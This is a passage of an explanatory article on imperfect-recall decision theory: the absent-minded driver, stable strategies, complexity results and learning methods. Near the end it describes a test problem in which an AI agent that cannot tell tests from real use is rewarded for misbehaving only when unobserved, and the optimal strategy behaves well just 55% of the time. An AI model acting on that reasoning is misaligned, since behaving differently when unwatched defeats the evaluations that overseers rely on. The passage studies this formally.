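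Schwarz argues that the driver shouldn't hold anything fixed. In the usual formula, q is meant to be the driver's probability of continuing at the other intersection. According to Schwarz, q is the driver's probability of continuing at any intersection he reaches, including this one, so it has to change when he considers a different choice. Holding it fixed would also be circular, because the driver would need to know what he is going to choose before he could work out what to choose. Combined with path-based beliefs, this reasoning yields the planning payoff, so the driver chooses the best plan.

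Aumann and colleagues need to distinguish between expecting the driver's choices to match and causing them to match. A driver can be certain that he will do the same thing at both intersections without his choice at one influencing his choice at the other. This explains why he treats his behaviour at the other intersection as given when he checks his present choice. But it doesn't explain how he could select one stable strategy over another, because to do that he has to compare what would happen if he behaved differently at both intersections.

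Their best answer is that such a comparison is planning, wherever the driver makes it. A driver at an intersection who asks which strategy would be best if he followed it throughout the trip is solving the problem he faced in the bar. If he compares strategies by their planning payoff, he gets the same answer whether he considers every p or only the stable ones, because the best p overall is always stable. He can then check his present choice by their test and find no reason to change it.

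Wei Dai and dadadarren could accept all of this but could fairly add that the driver no longer has to plan before he starts. He needs a map and the ability to repeat a calculation. He has to remember a decision made in the bar only if the calculation leaves a tie or he can't count on himself to repeat it.

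## Finding the best stable strategy by computation, 2018 to 2026

The driver's calculation is short enough to repeat at every intersection. An agent with more choices to make, or more information sets, may face a calculation that no known method can finish in a reasonable time. Such an agent may still be able to find a stable strategy, but not the best one.

### Stable strategies and slopes

The planning payoff on the road with payoffs of 7, 0, 22 and 2 is a polynomial in the probability of continuing. Every problem of this kind has such a polynomial, because the chance of following a path is a product of the probabilities of the actions on it. A planning-optimal strategy is a global maximum of the polynomial. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues proved that the action-optimal strategies are exactly the points that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test in optimization. (The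 Kuhn in the name is Harold Kuhn, who also proved the equivalence of mixed and behavioural strategies.)

To apply the test to the driver, let c be his probability of continuing and e his probability of exiting. His planning payoff is

7e + 22c²e + 2c³.

If we treat c and e as separate variables, the payoff rises at a rate of 7 + 22c² with e (exiting) and 44ce + 6c² with c (continuing). The conditions require that all the actions the driver uses have the same rate and that no unused action has a higher one. Otherwise he could gain by moving a little probability to the action with the higher rate.

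| Probability of continuing | Rate for exiting | Rate for continuing | Conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | Yes, since he only exits |
| 7/30 | about 8.20 | about 8.20 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 29 | 6 | No, since exiting has the higher rate |

Each rate is the expected number of decisions per trip multiplied by the payoff the driver expects, with frequency beliefs, from taking that action now. With a fair coin, he makes 1.75 decisions per trip on average and expects 50/7 from either action, so both rates are 12.5.

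Conversely, one can turn any polynomial into a decision problem. Tewolde and colleagues do this for 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z are the probabilities of going left at three information sets. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks the first, the agent gets 4 for going left twice at the x set and once at the y set. If it picks the second, the agent gets −6 for going left once at each set. Otherwise the agent gets 0. Decision problems with imperfect recall can therefore have as many separate peaks as polynomials can, and finding the best strategy is as hard as finding a polynomial's highest peak.

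### Two information sets

An evidential agent assumes that a change it makes now applies on every visit to the same information set, so it compares all the strategies for that set at once. An evidential equilibrium is a strategy that such an agent has no reason to change at any single information set. Every best plan is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is action-optimal.

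The driver has only one information set, so his evidential equilibria are simply his best plans.

With two information sets, an evidential agent can get stuck again, even if it is not absent-minded. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, show this with a problem like the one with the letters:

| | Then l | Then r |
|---|---|---|
| **First L** | 1 | 0 |
| **First R** | 0 | 2 |

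L followed by l remains stable under evidential reasoning, because the agent visits each information set only once and a change at one is not evidence of a change at the other. It would be stable even if R followed by r had a payoff of a million.

### How hard it is to find the best strategy

Suppose an interviewer asks an agent three yes-or-no questions, A, B and C, and the agent forgets each answer as soon as it has given it. The interviewer has secretly picked one of four rules at random. The agent gets 1 if its answers satisfy the rule and 0 otherwise:

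- Say yes to A, B or C.
- Say no to A, or yes to B or C.
- Say no to B, or yes to A or C.
- Say no to C, or yes to A or B.

An agent that always says no breaks only the first rule, so its average payoff is 3/4. Changing only its answer to A would satisfy the first rule but break the second, and changing only its answer to B or C would also satisfy the first rule but break another. Always saying no is therefore stable, although saying yes to A and B would satisfy every rule. Even tossing a coin for every answer would give a higher average payoff, 7/8.

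With three questions, the agent can try all eight sets of answers, but with 100 questions there are about 10³⁰ sets. Suppose there are also several hundred rules, each concerning three of the questions. Deciding whether any set of answers satisfies every rule is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in all cases. Tewolde and colleagues used this construction to show that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it could also be used to quickly solve satisfiability and thousands of other problems considered intractable.

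A stable set of answers is much easier to find. The agent can start with any answers and change one whenever this satisfies more rules. Each change increases the number of satisfied rules by at least one, so with 500 rules the agent can make at most 500 changes. It will also end up satisfying at least three quarters of the rules. Changing any one of the three answers in a broken rule would repair that rule. Once no single change can increase the number of satisfied rules, every change must break at least as many rules as it repairs. Adding this up over all the questions gives at least three satisfied rules for every broken one.

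The general results show a similar difference. Some problems have only irrational probabilities as solutions, so the agent looks for an approximate solution, in which no permitted change gains more than a small amount. The difficulty depends on how small that amount has to be:

| What the agent looks for | Moderate precision | Very high precision |
|---|---|---|
| An action-optimal strategy | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |
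| An evidential equilibrium, with a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set | Polynomial time | PLS-complete |
| Whether any strategy reaches a given planning payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists usually regard as manageable. Problems in the classes CLS and PLS always have a solution, and one can find it by repeated improvement, though this may take an enormous number of steps. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Computer scientists believe that CLS problems are easier as a class than PLS problems, and that neither class contains NP-hard problems.

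Finding the best stable strategy is no easier than finding the best plan, because the two are the same. Ranking stable strategies by their payoff at an information set doesn't help either. Tewolde and colleagues showed that it is also NP-hard to decide whether any action-optimal strategy reaches a given payoff by that measure. For an evidential agent with a single information set, every equilibrium is a best plan. The agent therefore has no inferior equilibria to avoid, but finding any equilibrium requires finding a best plan, which is also NP-hard if the information set can have many actions.

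None of this is a problem for the driver, who has one information set and two actions. His planning payoff depends on a single number, and he can find the number that maximizes it even on a very long road. The objection that he would just choose the best strategy therefore still holds for him. But an agent in a large enough problem may be unable to find the best strategy. It would then have a practical reason to plan in advance, since it might have only a few seconds at each decision but could spend a week on the calculation before it starts and remember the result.

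Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning suits agents with limited computing power, since its equilibria are easier to find. Such agents could at least compute an equilibrium, but an agent that finds L followed by l has no assurance that this strategy is good.

### What a poor equilibrium can cost

An absent-minded agent may do badly because it forgets or because it is in the wrong equilibrium. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the loss from forgetting. They define the value of recall as the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. In the original absent-minded driver problem, a driver with perfect recall gets 4 and an absent-minded driver with the best plan gets 4/3, so the value of recall is 3.

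They also derive an upper limit on the value of recall for agents that follow the best plan. For each path, they find the highest probability with which an absent-minded agent can take it. On the road with three exits, the path to the third exit requires two decisions to continue and one to exit, so its highest probability is (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/27. Multiplying each path's payoff by its highest probability gives 7, 0, about 3.26 and 2. In a problem without chance events, the value of recall is at most the highest payoff divided by the largest of these products. Here that limit is 22/7, which is also the actual value of recall.

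The following table separates the two losses. The last road comes from Tewolde and colleagues and has a planning payoff of 6p²(1−p).

| Payoffs at the exits and the end | Perfect recall | Best stable strategy | Worst stable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 7, 0, 22, 2 | 22 | 7 | 6.31 |
| 0, 0, 6, 0 | 6 | 0.89 | 0 |

Forgetting causes nearly all of the loss on the road with payoffs of 7, 0, 22 and 2, but none on the road with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, where the whole loss comes from the equilibrium. On the last road, a driver who always exits gets 0, and continuing just once wouldn't help him because the second exit also has a payoff of 0.

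For some problems, one can guarantee that no evidential equilibrium is very bad. Berker and colleagues borrow a method that Tim Roughgarden developed for games with several players. Suppose there is a reference strategy with the following property. Whatever the agent is doing now, if it switched to the reference strategy at one information set picked at random, its average payoff would be at least λ times the best possible payoff minus μ times its current one. In an evidential equilibrium, no such switch raises the payoff. If the current payoff is u and the best is B, then

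u ≥ λB − μu, and so u ≥ λB/(1+μ).

The strength of the guarantee depends on the problem. For the agent with the letters, it can't exceed half the best payoff, because L followed by l yields 1 and R followed by r yields 2. The guarantee extends to all action-optimal strategies only if the agent isn't absent-minded, so it doesn't apply to an absent-minded driver who reasons causally.

An agent may also be unable to find out how much it stands to lose. Berker and colleagues show that, for the worst equilibria, even approximating the value of recall to within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

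### Whether small errors remove the poor strategies

Better memory can add a poor equilibrium. Suppose the exits on the road with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2 have different signs, so the driver always knows where he is. Without the signs, an evidential driver always continues and gets 2. With them, he has two information sets, and exiting at both becomes an equilibrium. He exits at the first because he would exit at the second, and his plan for the second doesn't affect his payoff because he never gets there. Berker and colleagues give an example in which perfect recall creates this kind of equilibrium even for an agent who reasons causally. The new equilibrium can be worse by any factor.

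Game theorists usually exclude such equilibria by assuming that people make occasional mistakes. If the driver sometimes misses the first exit, he will reach the second, where continuing yields 2 and exiting yields 0. He should therefore plan to continue there and, given that plan, he should also continue at the first exit.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, adapted several refinements of this kind to forgetful players. Like Aumann and colleagues, they assumed that a player controls only the present action. They defined four equilibrium concepts, each stricter than the last. The strictest is based on Selten's perfect equilibrium, which allows for small errors by the players. They proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of each type, and that the four concepts agree with the standard ones when players have perfect recall. Berker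 and colleagues used one of the four and added a counterpart for evidential reasoning. With these concepts, a single agent with perfect recall has no equilibrium worse than its best plan.

The absent-minded driver doesn't get the same benefit. Suppose he plans to always exit on the road with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, but continues by mistake 1% of the time. The weighted total on this road is 4q − 1, where q is now the probability of a mistake. It comes to −0.96, so he should still exit whenever he can, as he should at any error rate below 1/4. As the errors become rarer, his strategy approaches always exiting, so that strategy passes the test. His mistakes sometimes take him to the second intersection, but he doesn't know when he is there, and he is there too rarely for it to affect his decision.

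Small errors do rule out always exiting on the road with payoffs of 0, 0, 6 and 0. The slope of the planning payoff there is 12p − 18p², which is positive for any small p above zero. A driver who makes rare mistakes might already be at the second or third intersection, or might continue by mistake at the next one, so continuing now gives him some chance of getting the 6. Always exiting passed the original test only because continuing and exiting had the same expected payoff when he made no mistakes.

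The randomized strategies, including 7/30 and 1/4, also survive. A driver who follows one of them already uses both actions and reaches every intersection, so small errors don't lead him to any new action or intersection.

There is a reason to allow strategies like these. Lambert and colleagues describe a game in which a policeman chases the absent-minded driver and must wait either at the first exit or at the end of the highway. A camera at the second exit always catches her, and she gets 1 if she escapes. If she continues with probability p and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, her payoff is

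p²q + (1−p)(1−q).

For any fixed q above zero, this curve bends upward, so if she could choose p for the whole trip, randomizing would never be her best option. But whenever she follows a pure strategy, the policeman can catch her, which gives her a reason to switch. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

If she controls only her present action, there is an equilibrium in which p is about 0.62 and q is about 0.45. Her payoff is then about 0.38, the lowest point on her curve. Always exiting would give her 0.55 against the same policeman. A rule that excluded all such low points would also exclude this equilibrium.

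Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can leave an unrealistic equilibrium in place, and they cite a game about a password as an example. They say their concepts may be less relevant when the goal is to give a player more control over future actions. Berker and colleagues also found a problem in which partially improving memory creates a worse equilibrium that their refinement for evidential reasoning doesn't remove.

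### Letting the starting point decide

An agent that can't compare all strategies may improve its current one step by step. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which computes the slope of the planning payoff at the current strategy and changes the strategy slightly in the direction that raises the payoff. On the road with three exits, the slope is −7 + 44p − 60p². If the driver starts at p = 0.2, the slope is −0.6, so he continues a little less often at each step until he reaches p = 0. If he starts at p = 0.3, the slope is 0.8, and he ends at p = 1/2.

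The strategy of 7/30, which seemed useless as a way to drive, separates the starting points that lead to the best strategy from those that lead to the fair coin. If he picks his starting point at random and takes small steps, he has only a 23% chance of ending with the best strategy and a 77% chance of ending with the fair coin.

On the road with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, the dividing line is 1/4, so learning from a random start leads to the worse strategy a quarter of the time. If every exit after the first has a payoff of 0, the dividing line rises to 56% with five exits and 78% with 15. These values equal the trust in himself that the driver needed on those roads. He is more likely to learn to leave at the first exit on a longer road, even though driving to the end has twice the payoff.

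The step size also affects which strategy the driver finds. Suppose that on the road with three exits he changes p by a tenth of the slope each time, stopping at 0 if the step would take p below 0. From any starting point above 2/3, his first step takes him down past both 1/2 and 7/30, and he then moves to 0. This overshooting raises his chance of finding the best strategy from 23% to 57%.

Regret matching does even better on this road. It keeps a running total for each action of how much more the agent would have gained by favouring it, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. Starting from p = 0.3, the driver first switches to always continuing, then to continuing with a probability of about 0.02, and then to always exiting. He also ends up always exiting from nearly every other starting point. But on the road with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, regret matching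 has the same dividing line as gradient ascent.

*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that a variant of regret matching converges to action-optimal strategies in decision problems with imperfect recall. The variant is therefore guaranteed to reach a stable strategy, but not necessarily a good one. Tewolde and colleagues give examples where gradient ascent finds the best strategy and regret matching finds the worst, where the reverse happens, and where both do badly. In one example where both do badly, the agent gets 0.1 at one stable strategy and 8.1 at the best one, and more than 95% of starting points lead to the worse strategy.

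They also compared the methods on 61 larger problems, some with millions of decision points, and reported the median of 12 random starts. Regret matching reached the highest payoff found by any method in about 70% of the problems, and basic gradient ascent in 44%. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the global maximum, finished on only 28%.

The starting point and method mattered most in problems with randomly generated trees and payoffs between 0 and 1. In one of these, Gurobi found a strategy worth 1.00, the highest possible payoff, while gradient ascent reached 0.95 and regret matching 0.92. In another, Gurobi's best strategy when time ran out was worth 0.69, compared with 0.55 for gradient ascent and 0.65 for regret matching.

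In a second group of problems, the learning methods all reached the same payoffs, which were the best possible wherever Gurobi finished. These problems describe an AI agent that can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use. In the simplest example, the agent gets 10 for bad behaviour in real use and 1 for good behaviour, but nothing if it behaves badly in a test. There are at most two tests, and each one takes place with probability 4/5 if the agent has got that far. If it behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

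(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

Like the driver's problem, this one has several stable strategies. Always behaving badly is stable and worth 2, while the best strategy, behaving well about 55% of the time, is worth 2.43. Gradient ascent leads to the worse strategy only if g, the probability of behaving well, starts below about 0.02, so an agent that learns this way from a random start will almost never end up with it.

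An agent can improve its chances of finding the best strategy by learning from several starting points and keeping the strategy with the highest planning payoff. On the road with three exits, a driver who learns in small steps from 12 random starting points would find the best strategy about 96% of the time.

If he uses only one random start, his average payoff depends on whether he does the calculation in the bar or on the road. In the bar, he would choose always exiting with probability 7/30 and the fair coin with probability 23/30, for an average payoff of 6.62. If he repeated the calculation at every intersection with a new random start, he might reach different answers on the same trip. He would continue with probability 23/60 at each intersection and average only 6.42. He can avoid this loss by using the same starting point every time, or by working out his strategy in the bar and remembering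 it.
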